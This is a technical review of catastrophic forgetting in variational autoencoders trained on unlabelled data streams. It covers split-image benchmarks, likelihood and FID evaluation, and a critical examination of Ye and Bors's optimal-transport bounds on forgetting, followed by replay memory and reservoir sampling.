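# Catastrophic forgetting in generative models trained on streams without task labels: replay memory, added components and shared modules

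## Variational autoencoders, unlabelled data streams and the split image benchmarks

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of performance on earlier data when a neural network's weights change to fit later data. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989 in networks that learned one task after another. Researchers in continual learning have since looked for ways to train networks on changing data without this loss. They built most of their methods for classifiers, which assign each image to a category.

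Generative models also forget, and they have more to forget than classifiers because they learn the distribution of their training data and can produce new examples from it. In *Continual Learning for Generative AI*, Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain that a classifier models $P(y|x)$, the probability of a label given an image, and forgets when its decision boundaries drift, whereas a generative model has to retain $P(x)$, the distribution of the images themselves. For example, drawing a 3 takes much more knowledge of how people write it than telling it from an 8 does.

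The problem is harder still when the data arrive as a stream and nothing marks when their distribution changes. Much of the work on this case uses the variational autoencoder (VAE), and much of that work comes from Fei Ye and Adrian Bors at the University of York.

### The variational autoencoder

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, assumed that every image $x$ arises in two steps. First comes a draw of a latent code $z$, a short vector of numbers, from a fixed prior distribution $p(z)$, normally a standard Gaussian. Then comes a draw of the image from a distribution $p_\theta(x|z)$, whose parameters a neural network with weights $\theta$ computes from the code. This network is the decoder. Ideally, training would raise the log-probability of the data under the model,

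$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log \int p_\theta(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz,$$

but the integral runs over every possible code, and with a neural network inside it there is no closed form and no cheap way to compute it.

A second network, the encoder, gets round the difficulty. Given an image, the encoder (with weights $\phi$) outputs the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a Gaussian $q_\phi(z|x)$ over the codes that could plausibly have produced that image. For any such distribution the following identity holds:

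$$\log p_\theta(x) = \mathcal{L}(x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z|x)\big).$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. So $\mathcal{L}(x)$ can never exceed the log-likelihood, hence its name, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The gap between the two is exactly the encoder's error in approximating the true distribution over codes. Kingma and Welling rewrote the bound in a form that a computer can optimise:

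$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The expectation on the left is the reconstruction term, which is high when the decoder can reconstruct the original image from codes drawn from the encoder's output. If the decoder outputs a Gaussian with fixed variance $\tau^2$ around a predicted image $g(z)$, the term equals the expected value of $-\|x-g(z)\|^2/2\tau^2$ plus a constant, so maximising it reduces the squared pixel error. For black-and-white images, the decoder is usually Bernoulli and outputs a probability $p_j$ for each pixel $x_j$. The term is then the expected value of $\sum_j [x_j\log p_j + (1-x_j)\log(1-p_j)]$.

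The KL term penalizes codes that stray from the prior. With Gaussian distributions it has the closed form $\tfrac12\sum_j(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2)$. Without the penalty, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, the encoder could collapse into a deterministic map, and the VAE would become an ordinary autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder's latent space can have regions that correspond to no training image, and codes from those regions decode to nonsense. This is relevant to several of the continual-learning experiments discussed later, which give the KL term almost no weight.

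Training adjusts both networks at once. The encoder computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the program draws random noise $\epsilon$ and sets $z=\mu+\sigma\odot\epsilon$ (element by element), and the decoder reconstructs the image from $z$. Because $\epsilon$ does not depend on the weights, gradients can pass through $z$ into the encoder. Each update uses a minibatch, a small random sample of the dataset, whose gradient on average equals the gradient over the whole dataset.

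That last step assumes what *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) states explicitly, that the data are independent samples from a distribution that does not change. Kingma and Welling remarked in 2013 that their method could also apply to streaming data, but they assumed a fixed dataset for simplicity. If a stream delivers only zeros for a while and then only ones, each batch of ones gives a sound gradient for ones but no information about zeros.

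### Estimating the log-likelihood

The ELBO is a poor yardstick for comparing models, since it understates the log-likelihood by an amount that nobody knows and that differs from model to model. A low value may come from a bad decoder or only from a bad encoder. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, offered a tighter bound. Take $k$ codes from the encoder's distribution instead of one, give each the weight $w_i = p_\theta(x,z_i)/q_\phi(z_i|x)$, and take the logarithm of the average weight:

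$$\mathcal{L}_k(x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k w_i\Big].$$

With $k=1$ this is the ELBO. Burda and colleagues proved that increasing $k$ never loosens the bound, and that if the weights are bounded, the bound approaches the true log-likelihood as $k$ grows. This is because the average weight is an unbiased estimate of $p_\theta(x)$, and an average over many codes is less affected by a few that explain the image badly.

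The formula is used as a training objective with a modest $k$ and for evaluation with a large one. Ye and Bors (2022), in *Continual Variational Autoencoder Learning via Online Cooperative Memorization*, trained some of their VAEs with 50 codes per image. For evaluation, their text gives 5,000 codes, but the caption to their main results gives 1,000. With either number, the result is still a lower-bound estimate, and *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* warns that importance weighting works poorly in high-dimensional latent spaces.

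The scores on these benchmarks are negative, and scores nearer zero are better. They use natural logarithms, so a gain of 10 means the model gives a typical test image about 22,000 times its previous probability. Ye and Bors first reduce every pixel to black or white and use the Bernoulli decoder, so these scores are not comparable with likelihoods computed on grey-scale or colour images.

### Training without task labels

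In most continual learning, a model trains on a sequence of datasets, called tasks, losing access to each one when the next begins, and is finally tested on data from all of them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) calls this arrangement task-aware and divides it by what changes between tasks and what the model receives at test time. In task-incremental learning, each task has its own set of labels, and the model receives the task's identity with each test image. Class-incremental learning also adds new classes with each task, but the model doesn't receive the task's identity at test time. In domain-incremental learning, the labels stay the same while the kind of input changes, and the model again doesn't receive the identity. In all three settings, the boundaries between tasks are known during training.

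Task-free continual learning removes that knowledge. The setting goes back to *Task-Free Continual Learning* (Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars, 2018), which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2019. In this setting, a system receives a few consecutive samples at a time from an endless stream. The samples are not independent of one another, and their distribution can change at any moment, abruptly or gradually, without notice.

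Aljundi and colleagues objected that nearly all earlier methods used the task boundary as a cue. Memory Aware Synapses, which they adapted, estimates how much each weight matters to what the network has learned, then penalises changes to the weights that matter most. It makes this estimate when a task is over and training has settled. An unlabelled stream doesn't mark when that happens, so Aljundi and colleagues looked for a signal in the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Their version keeps a sliding window of recent loss values. When both the mean and the variance in the window fall below set thresholds, it treats the plateau as a sign of stable learning and updates the importance estimates. It then waits for the loss to climb well above the level of the last plateau, which suggests unfamiliar data, before looking for another plateau. A buffer of at most 100 hard examples makes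 the process more stable.

They tested this on recognising actors' faces in television series and on steering a robot away from obstacles. On six episodes of *The Big Bang Theory*, plain online training improved accuracy at first, but it began to decline after the third episode. With the new method, accuracy kept rising and ended level with that of a network trained on the same data in shuffled order. Repeated passes over the shuffled data did only 8% better. This was fairly good evidence that a network can learn without task boundaries, but every experiment used some supervision. In the face experiments, either an annotator said whether two tracks of faces belonged to the same person, or the program used the fact that two faces in one frame must belong to different people. The robot imitated a rule-based controller that had access to a laser range finder.

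A VAE trained on an unlabelled stream receives only images, so many methods built for classifiers lack information they need. Penalties on changes to important weights need a substitute for the signal that a task has ended. Networks with a separate output layer for each task need the task's identity to choose a layer. Many memory methods balance their stored examples by class, which requires labels. For example, Continual Prototype Evolution (CoPE), a 2021 method for classifiers, stores the same number of examples of every class. Wang and colleagues rate unsupervised continual learning as the hardest variety, partly because the lack of labels also removes much of the feedback that could be used to measure forgetting.

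A memory buffer that discards images at random, however, needs neither task identity nor class labels, so Ye and Bors (2023) overstate the case in *Learning Dynamic Latent Spaces for Lifelong Generative Modelling* when they write that memory buffers and generators of past data require both. Some more selective methods can also do without them. Ye and Bors noted in 2022 that maximally interfered retrieval, a 2019 method that replays the stored examples most at risk from the next update, had trained VAEs as well as classifiers in the task-free setting. The loss signal of Aljundi and colleagues also carries over to VAEs, whose loss is the negative ELBO. In both papers, Ye and Bors use changes in this loss to decide when a model should grow.

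### How the streams are built

Experimenters need to control how the stream changes, so they usually build it by dividing up a familiar image dataset. The simplest case is Split MNIST, made from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Ye and Bors sort the training images by digit into ten parts and join the parts end to end, so that all the images of one digit pass before the next digit begins. They feed the stream to the model in small batches that do not overlap. At each step the model has access only to the current batch and whatever its own memory holds. Each digit has about 6,000 training images, so with batches of 64 the model would go through about 90 updates on one digit before the next appeared.

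The experimenter uses the class labels to order the images, then withholds the labels from the model. The boundaries in the stream are sharp, but the model is not told where they are. In the literature on classifiers, Split MNIST often means five parts with two digits each.

The other streams follow the same plan or join several datasets together:

| Stream | Images | Order of arrival | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
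| Split MNIST | Handwritten digits | Ten parts, one class each | Log-likelihood |
| Split Fashion | Small pictures of clothing | Ten parts, one class each | Log-likelihood |
| Split MNIST-Fashion | Both of the above | Class by class through both datasets | Log-likelihood |
| Cross-Domain | Split MNIST-Fashion and OMNIGLOT, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets | Class by class, except that the OMNIGLOT images are unsorted | Log-likelihood |
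| MFO | MNIST, Fashion and OMNIGLOT | Random draws, regardless of class | Log-likelihood |
| Split CIFAR10 | Small colour photographs | Ten parts, one class each | FID and Inception Score |
| Split Tiny-ImageNet | Colour photographs in 200 classes | Ten parts, several classes each | FID and Inception Score |

The joined streams test a larger shift than a single dataset can, because moving from digits to shoes changes nearly everything about the images, while moving from one digit to another keeps their general look. MFO, which Ye and Bors introduced in 2023 as a general streaming setting, is unusual in the group because it consists of random samples from several datasets. If these samples mix the three datasets throughout, the distribution hardly changes over time and there is little to forget. Aljundi and colleagues had already found that their method helped less as a stream came closer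 to independent samples.

### Scoring images: FID and Inception Score

For colour photographs, Ye and Bors replace likelihood with two measures of how the images look. Both rely on Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

The Inception Score needs only the model's output. Inception assigns each image a distribution $p(y|x)$ over its classes, and averaging over all the images gives an overall distribution $p(y)$. The score is

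$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big),$$

and higher is better. It rises when the classifier is confident about each image and when the images as a set cover many classes. No real image enters the calculation, so the score cannot register whether the output resembles the data that the model trained on.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) makes that comparison. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), a paper on a rival family of generative models, introduced it. One runs the real images and the model's images through Inception, records the network's internal features in place of its class predictions, and fits a Gaussian to each set. If the means are $m_r$ and $m_g$ and the covariances $C_r$ and $C_g$, then

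$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m_r-m_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C_r+C_g-2(C_rC_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

A lower FID is better, and two sets with identical means and covariances score zero. In the 2017 paper's tests on increasingly damaged images, FID followed the level of damage more consistently than the Inception Score did.

Either measure can be applied to a VAE's reconstructions or to the images it generates. To reconstruct a test image, the VAE encodes it and then decodes the resulting code back into an image. To generate an image, it decodes a code drawn from the prior, without an input image. Ye and Bors score reconstructions in both papers, although the 2023 paper presents the figures as a test of generative capability.

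Reconstructing a test image is easier than generating a new one, because the test image supplies the information about what to draw. To generate, the decoder has to turn codes sampled from the prior into images of every class in the stream, including old classes, with no example to start from. A model can therefore reconstruct well but generate poorly, and the training in these experiments probably makes this gap wider than usual. For the colour datasets, Ye and Bors multiply the KL term by 0.01 to avoid what they call over-regularisation. This favours accurate reconstruction, but it also weakens the pressure on the encoder to keep its codes in regions where the prior has high probability. The log-likelihood scores are less affected by this problem, because the importance-weighted estimate gives a low weight to codes far from the prior.

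Nor do any of these figures measure forgetting directly. Wang and colleagues define forgetting over $T$ tasks as

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_T,X_t)-\mathcal{L}(\theta_t,X_t)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ here stands for performance on the test set $X_t$ of task $t$ (FID or Inception Score, for a generative model), $\theta_t$ for the weights just after that task and $\theta_T$ for the weights at the end. With FID, a positive $F$ means that the model has got worse at its earlier tasks. The formula needs a measurement at the close of every task. An experimenter who built the stream could take one, but Ye and Bors evaluate once, after the last batch, on test images from the whole stream. A poor final score can mean that the model lost the early classes or that it never learned them well.

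### Four answers to forgetting

A replay memory keeps a limited number of real past images and mixes them into later training. An expanding mixture adds a component, usually another VAE, when new data don't fit the existing ones, and freezes the old components so that later training doesn't change their weights. Shared modules limit how much the model grows, because several components use the same part of an encoder or decoder. Generative replay stores no images and instead trains on images generated by a model of the past data.

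## How a VAE loses earlier distributions

Every training step changes a VAE's weights in the direction that raises the ELBO of the current images. To a first approximation, a small step of size $\eta$ on a current image $x$ changes the ELBO of an older image $x'$ by

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(x') \approx \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(x')\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(x),$$

where both gradients run over all the weights of the encoder and decoder. When the gradients point in similar directions, the step helps both images, so learning one digit can improve another. When they point in opposing directions, the older image loses. Shuffled training would soon bring another image like $x'$ and undo most of the damage, but a stream sorted by class does not. Nothing in the training signal registers the loss either, because calculating it would take the gradient for $x'$, which is no longer available.

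For a Gaussian decoder with variance 1/2, the gradient of the reconstruction term with respect to the predicted image $g(z)$ is $2(x-g(z))$, so each update moves the output towards the current images. Keeping the codes for old and new images in separate parts of the latent space would help protect the old images, but the KL term pulls the codes of every batch towards the same prior. During a long run of ones, with no region reserved for zeros, the codes for ones spread into the region that zeros used, and the decoder learns to output ones there. A random draw from the prior then decodes to a one. The encoder also changes, so it may map an old zero to a code that now decodes to a one.

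This account of the latent space follows from the form of the objective, and the amount of overlap will differ between networks. The overlap is probably smaller in Ye and Bors's colour experiments, which use a reduced KL weight, but all codes still pass through the same decoder weights.

The VAE objective fails to protect old data and even slightly rewards forgetting them, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose half the past data are the number 0 and half are the number 4. The decoder is Gaussian with variance 1/2, so its log-density at its own mean is $-\tfrac12\log\pi\approx-0.57$. A model that remembers both values gives half of the prior to each. With an ideal encoder, its ELBO is $-0.57-\log 2\approx-1.27$ on every data point, where $\log 2$ is the KL penalty for telling the two halves apart. Now only 4s arrive. If the decoder learns to output 4 for every code, the KL penalty disappears.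 The ELBO on a 4 rises to −0.57, while the ELBO on a 0 falls to −16.57. Forgetting the 0s therefore improves the ELBO on the current data by 0.69.

### The loss in trained models

*Task-Free Continual Generative Modelling Via Dynamic Teacher-Student Framework* (Ye and Bors, 2025) includes a baseline with no protection against forgetting, which keeps training on whatever arrives. After a stream of celebrity faces followed by pictures of chairs, its generated images had an FID of 35.79 on the faces and 9.90 on the chairs. A model that also replayed a random sample of past images scored 20.82 and 11.04. Of the eight methods compared, the unprotected baseline was the worst on the faces and the best on the chairs, as expected if new data overwrite old.

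Results on a longer stream of six datasets are less clear. The unprotected model had an average FID of 194.0. Its FID on CIFAR10, the last dataset, was 216.4, while every other method scored between 68.5 and 113.3 on that dataset. Forgetting cannot explain a bad score on the newest data, so this model must also have failed to learn CIFAR10.

The number of updates probably matters too. *Appendix for Continual Variational Autoencoder Learning via Online Cooperative Memorization* (Ye and Bors, 2022) specifies 100 epochs of training at each step of the stream. The model therefore receives at least 9,000 updates over the roughly 90 batches of one MNIST digit, although these updates also use stored images.

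The supplement also contains an attempt to measure the loss directly. For each batch, it compares the final model's ELBO with that of an auxiliary VAE trained on all the batches up to that point, and averages the absolute differences. On Split MNIST, the memory that Ye and Bors propose gave smaller differences than random selection. However, the measure is hard to interpret because taking the absolute value penalizes improvement on an old batch as much as forgetting it.

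### An upper bound from optimal transport

Ye and Bors proposed in 2022 to explain forgetting with optimal transport, the theory of how cheaply one distribution can be turned into another. If moving a unit of probability from $x$ to $y$ costs $\|x-y\|^2$, the lowest possible total cost is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, written $W$ here. Let $P$ be the distribution of the data on which one judges the model, $M$ the distribution of the images in its memory, and $G$ the distribution of the images that the decoder makes from codes drawn from the prior. For a Gaussian decoder with variance 1/2, Theorem 1 is

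$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\mathcal{L}(x)] \le -\tfrac12\log\pi - W(P,G).$$

The average ELBO on the data is at most a constant minus the distance between the data and what the model generates.

The proof starts from the reconstruction term, which for this decoder is the negative squared error plus the constant. Dropping the KL penalty can only raise the total. If the codes of all the images together reproduce the prior, encoding every image and decoding the result transports $P$ to $G$. The average squared error is therefore at least $W(P,G)$, the minimum over all ways of transporting $P$ to $G$.

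In the example, the data lie half at 0 and half at 4, and the generator outputs only 4. Half of the probability has to move a distance of 4, so $W=\tfrac12\cdot 4^2=8$, and the average ELBO is at most $-8-0.57=-8.57$. The model reaches this limit, since its ELBO is −0.57 at 4 and −16.57 at 0, which average to −8.57.

The theorem's constant is correct only for a single pixel. For $d$ pixels it should be $-\tfrac d2\log\pi$. The theorem also requires $G$ to be the distribution of the decoder's mean images, without the pixel noise that the paper's definition adds. It does not directly bound the likelihood scores that Ye and Bors publish, because they use a Bernoulli decoder in those tests.

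The proviso about the codes is more serious. When the model that retains both values is evaluated on the 0s alone, half of its samples lie at 4, so again $W=8$ and the formula gives a ceiling of −8.57, but its actual ELBO on the 0s is −1.27. The formula fails because the encoder maps every 0 to one half of the prior, so the codes do not reproduce the whole prior. A VAE that gives each digit its own region of latent space violates the proviso in the same way whenever it is tested on a single digit.

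### From the generator to the memory

Theorem 1 compares the data with the generator. Theorem 2 brings in the memory, to show what happens when a model trains on images that do not represent the whole of $P$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\mathcal{L}] \le \mathbb{E}_M[\mathcal{L}] + 2W(M,G) - W(P,M) + F.$$

On the right are the average ELBO on the memory, twice the distance between the memory and the generated images, and, with a minus sign, the distance between the data and the memory. The remaining term is

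$$F=\mathbb{E}_M\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big]+\big|-R_M-W(M,G)\big|,$$

where $R_M$ is the average squared reconstruction error on the memory. $F$ therefore combines the KL cost of encoding the memory with a correction for the difference between reconstruction error and transport distance.

Ye and Bors conclude that a better ELBO on the memory does not necessarily mean a better ELBO on the data. They also conclude that a large distance between the data and the memory lowers the maximum ELBO on the data, and they identify this reduction with forgetting.

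The proof in *Appendix for Continual Variational Autoencoder Learning via Online Cooperative Memorization* gets from $W(P,G)$ to $W(P,M)$ by assuming that the cost satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Squared distances, unlike ordinary distances, do not satisfy it. For example, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

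To see whether the theorem survives, it helps to simplify it. The ELBO on the memory is $-\tfrac12\log\pi-R_M$ minus the KL cost, and the absolute value in $F$ equals $R_M+W(M,G)$. The reconstruction error and the KL cost cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\mathcal{L}] \le -\tfrac12\log\pi + 3W(M,G) - W(P,M).$$

With the data at 0, the generator at 1 and the memory at 2, the right-hand side is $3-4=-1$, ignoring the constant. The true value is also −1, so the inequality just holds, because the absolute value makes the correction larger than the proof needs. With the data at 0, the generator at 3 and the memory at 4, the right-hand side is $3-16=-13$ but the true value is −9, so Theorem 2 is false as printed.

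It is easy to repair. Young's inequality, in the form $(a+b)^2\le 2a^2+2b^2$, gives $W(P,M)\le 2W(P,G)+2W(M,G)$, and putting this into Theorem 1 gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\mathcal{L}] \le -\tfrac12\log\pi + W(M,G) - \tfrac12 W(P,M).$$

The distance between data and memory now counts for half as much, but a model whose generator closely matches a memory far from the data must still do badly on the data. In the example, the ceiling is −4.57, weaker than the −8.57 of Theorem 1 but still well below what a model that remembers both values achieves.

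The simplification also changes the meaning of the first conclusion. Ye and Bors attribute the weak link between the two ELBOs to the term $-W(P,M)$, but the ELBO on the memory cancels out of the bound. Their second conclusion, that a distant memory lowers the ceiling, holds only if the generator stays close to the memory. If the model has kept more than its memory contains, $W(M,G)$ is large and the ceiling rises. The bound also depends on the condition about the codes, which appears in Theorem 2 in the supplement but not in the paper's main text.

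Ye and Bors define $P$ as the distribution of the whole training stream, including batches that have not arrived yet. Early in training, the ELBO on $P$ is low mainly because the model has not seen most of the data. Theorem 2 bounds only the current ELBO, whereas forgetting is a drop from an earlier value.

### Whether the theory favours a diverse memory

Lemma 1 applies Theorem 2 to each class separately and adds up the results. The data-dependent terms are the distances $W(P_j,M)$ between each class $j$ and the memory. Ye and Bors argue that all these distances must be small for the model to do well on every class, so the memory should hold diverse images. A memory that over-represents the last few classes would make the model worse on the earlier ones.

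The advice is sensible, but the lemma does not support it. Let the classes be 0 and 4, and let a fraction $a$ of the memory be 4s. The distance from the first class to the memory is $16a$ and the distance from the second is $16(1-a)$. The sum is 16 for any $a$, so it is no smaller for a balanced memory than for one that contains only 4s, because each single class is far from the mixture. The same holds for any number of equally distant classes, if each is concentrated at a point. The lemma also concerns tests on one class at a time, where the proviso about the codes is least likely to hold.

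The repaired Theorem 2 gives better support, because it compares the memory with all the data pooled together. The distance is then $16\,|a-\tfrac12|$, which is zero for a balanced memory and 8 for one that contains only 4s. But this distance is smallest when the memory represents the data in their true proportions, which a random sample of the past roughly does. A memory of the most unusual images would be diverse but still far from the data. The selection rule that Ye and Bors derive from Lemma 1 could build such a memory, because it looks for images unlike those already stored.

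Their experiments in the same supplement are only partly informative. On Split MNIST, they trained a VAE with a memory that kept only recent images, and its ELBO on the full training set tended to fall as the stream went on. Since that set never changes, the fall is evidence of forgetting. But the plot compares this ELBO with that of the model with the diverse memory, which was measured on that model's own memory, an easier test. In another comparison, an expanding mixture and a baseline with random selection scored about the same on their memories, while the mixture scored higher on the full training set. This confirms that a good score on the memory does not guarantee a good score on the full training set, but it does not separate the effect of the memory from that of the extra components.

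### Lower bounds and what they can prove

If an upper bound on the ELBO is low, the model must do badly on the data, but a high upper bound is inconclusive. A lower bound guarantees that the model has retained the data when it is high, but a low value is compatible with both perfect retention and complete loss. Ye and Bors have published two such lower bounds.

The first is the Online ELBO, which Ye and Bors introduced in 2023. It concerns the log-likelihood of old data under the current model:

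$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta(x)] \ge \mathbb{E}_M[\mathcal{L}] - \mathrm{KL}(P\|M) - \big|\mathrm{KL}(M\|G)-\mathrm{KL}(P\|G)\big| - D.$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of one class's test images, and $G$ is the model's full distribution over images. The argument works for any data, not just a single class. $D$ is essentially the entropy of $P$ minus the entropy of $M$, so it measures how much more varied the old data are than the memory. If the memory and the old data have the same distribution, all the subtracted terms are zero and the ordinary ELBO remains.

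Ye and Bors then argue that a single model has a limitation. If the memory differs enough from the old data, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|M)$ is large, and they conclude that the ELBO on the memory will be far from the log-likelihood of the old data. This goes beyond the theorem, because a large subtracted term only lowers the floor. The term is also unnecessary. From the definition of KL divergence,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_M[\log p_\theta]=\mathrm{KL}(M\|G)-\mathrm{KL}(P\|G)-D,$$

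and the bound follows from this without $\mathrm{KL}(P\|M)$. What remains is correct but of little use for prediction, since it contains $\mathrm{KL}(P\|G)$, the model's own misfit on the old data. Anyone who could calculate that would already know whether the model had forgotten them.

The second lower bound comes from the teacher-student paper of 2025. There Ye and Bors let $P$ be the distribution of all the batches seen so far, which removes the problem of data that have not arrived. They compare $P$ with the memory by the discrepancy distance. Take two maps $h$ and $h'$ from a class $H$ of possible reconstructions, measure how much their outputs differ on average on $P$ and on $M$, and find the pair for which the two averages are furthest apart:

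$$\mathrm{disc}(P,M)=\sup_{h,h'\in H}\Big|\mathbb{E}_P\|h(x)-h'(x)\|^2-\mathbb{E}_M\|h(x)-h'(x)\|^2\Big|.$$

If $H$ contains the identity map, which returns every image unchanged, their Theorem 1 reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}_P[-\mathcal{L}] \le \mathbb{E}_M[-\mathcal{L}] + \mathrm{disc}(P,M) + |\mathrm{KL}_P-\mathrm{KL}_M|,$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_P$ and $\mathrm{KL}_M$ are the average KL costs of encoding the two sets. An upper limit on the negative ELBO is a floor under the ELBO. When the memory resembles the past by this measure and the encoding costs are similar, a good score on the memory carries over to the past.

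The paper's definitions include the identity map in $H$, but a VAE that compresses its input cannot reproduce every image exactly. Without the identity map, two more terms appear, one for the error of the best available reconstruction and one for the disagreement between the maps that best suit $P$ and $M$. The proof then applies the triangle inequality to squared errors, which do not satisfy it, so the constants would again have to grow. The version for finite samples also adds a penalty for the flexibility of $H$, which can be very large for a deep network.

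In their remarks, Ye and Bors write that a large discrepancy leads to a small ELBO on past data, "corresponding to the forgetting process". The theorem does not imply this, because the discrepancy depends on the two datasets and the class $H$, not on the trained model's weights.

Suppose the memory in the two-point example holds only 4s. We compare a model that now outputs only 4 with one that has kept both values. Let $H$ contain all maps with outputs between 0 and 4, so that the discrepancy is 8. For the Online ELBO, we treat each data value as a very narrow peak.

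| | Outputs only 4 | Keeps both values |
|---|---|---|
| Actual average ELBO on past data | −8.57 | −1.27 |
| Ceiling, Theorem 1 of 2022 | −8.57 | −0.57 |
| Ceiling, repaired Theorem 2 of 2022 | −4.57 | 3.43 |
| Floor, discrepancy bound of 2025 | −8.57 | −9.27 |
| Floor, Online ELBO as printed | none | none |
| Floor, Online ELBO without $\mathrm{KL}(P\Vert M)$ | −8.57 | −2.65 |

The upper bounds correctly show that the first model has lost something. The discrepancy lower bound is smaller for the second model than for the first, even though the second has forgotten nothing. The Online ELBO as printed gives no finite lower bound for either model, because $\mathrm{KL}(P\|M)$ is infinite when the memory contains no 0s.

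### General theories of forgetting

In the transport account, forgetting comes from a mismatch between the memory and the earlier distributions. *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the update rule instead. The paper considers a learner that trains for a few steps on data drawn from its own predictions. These data contain nothing new, so on average the learner's predictions should not change. If they do, the learner has lost information, and the size of the change measures its propensity to forget.

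The paper proves that exact Bayesian updating never forgets in this sense, although its parameters change with every observation. In one demonstration, a linear regression received the same four observations in different orders. The exact Bayesian learner ended in the same state each time, but gradient descent and a common approximation to Bayesian updating did not. A VAE normally trains by gradient descent on a single set of weights, so it is among the learners that forget.

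Sanati and colleagues measured forgetting in small networks even when the data distribution did not change, in generative modelling as well as in regression and classification, so a memory that matches the past perfectly may not prevent all loss. They also found that forgetting rose sharply at the boundary between tasks in a small classification problem, as expected from the transport account. In their regression experiments, training was most efficient with a moderate amount of forgetting, so eliminating it may slow the learning of new data.

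Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, study a learner that passes once through a sequence of tasks without replay. They measure forgetting by how far the weights move from the best weights for each earlier task. They square these distances, as in Theorem 2, and handle them with Young's inequality, which makes the constants larger. The result is an upper bound on forgetting, the counterpart of a lower bound on the ELBO. It holds only for convex losses, for which every local minimum is global, so it does not cover a VAE.

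In their bounds, a larger gap between the best weights for two tasks never reduces the limit on forgetting, but they point out that actual forgetting can behave differently. A 2021 study by Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu found the most forgetting between tasks of intermediate similarity, and exact results for linear models show that a larger gap can mean less forgetting. The same caution applies to the bounds of Ye and Bors, because a greater distance between past data and the memory can only raise them.

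Cao and colleagues also trained small classifiers on six tasks in sequence. On versions of MNIST with scrambled pixels, later training raised accuracy on earlier tasks by an average of 0.64 percentage points, but lowered it by 5.46 points when the last task was made less like the first. The amount of data had a larger effect. Increasing it from 1,500 to 5,000 images per task turned an average gain of 2.98 points into a loss of 15.56, and final accuracy fell from 72.52% to 57.89%. On CIFAR-100, a set of colour photographs in 100 classes, the loss grew from 18.01 to 25.29 points. They attribute this to the extra updates on the current task, which can push the weights further from what the earlier tasks need. These classifiers trained without stored data from earlier tasks, whereas most VAEs in the task-free experiments also train on stored images.

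## Storing past images for replay

Once an old image is discarded, the model can no longer compute the gradient that would keep it from forgetting that image. Replaying stored images alongside each new batch keeps that gradient available.

Storing past images has several advantages. A stored image remains a true sample of the earlier distribution however long the stream runs, whereas a generator that trains on its own output passes its errors on to the next round of training. A single VAE is enough, so there is no need to choose between components at test time. The simplest memories also work without detecting changes in the distribution, which is the hard part of learning from an unlabelled stream.

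In *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019) tested plain replay on classifiers that saw each image of the stream only once. They added ten stored images to each batch of ten new ones. This method outperformed both a penalty on changes to important weights and A-GEM, which uses stored examples only to correct the direction of each update. On CIFAR-100 divided into groups of five classes, a memory with one image per class raised final accuracy by 15 percentage points over training without a memory. With 13 images per class, the gain was about 28 points.

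Chaudhry and colleagues found that training a network repeatedly on the same few stored images improved its accuracy on other images of the old classes, even though overfitting seemed likely. They suggest that the data from later tasks act as a regulariser. However, their classifiers received the task's identity, even at test time. A generative model also has more to learn from the same few images, so it has a greater risk of overfitting.

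### Reservoir sampling

Reservoir sampling, which Jeffrey Vitter published in 1985, can choose which images to keep in memory when nobody knows how long the stream will be. It needs only a counter and a source of random numbers. The first $m$ images fill the $m$ slots of the memory. When a later image arrives, the $n$-th in the stream, the program draws a random whole number from 1 to $n$. If the number is $m$ or less, the new image replaces the image in the slot with that number. Otherwise the program discards the new image.

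After $n$ images, every image so far has the same probability $m/n$ of being in the memory. The proof is by induction. The newest image enters with probability $m/n$. An earlier image was in the memory with probability $m/(n-1)$, and it loses its place only if the program draws its slot, which has probability $1/n$. Its probability of still being there is

$$\frac{m}{n-1}\cdot\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)=\frac mn.$$

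On Split MNIST with 2,000 slots, the memory holds only images of zeros after the first digit, about 1,000 images of each digit after the second, and about 200 of each after the tenth. It reaches this balance without labels because the digits are about equally common in the stream. The resulting memory is close to the one that the repaired Theorem 2 favours.

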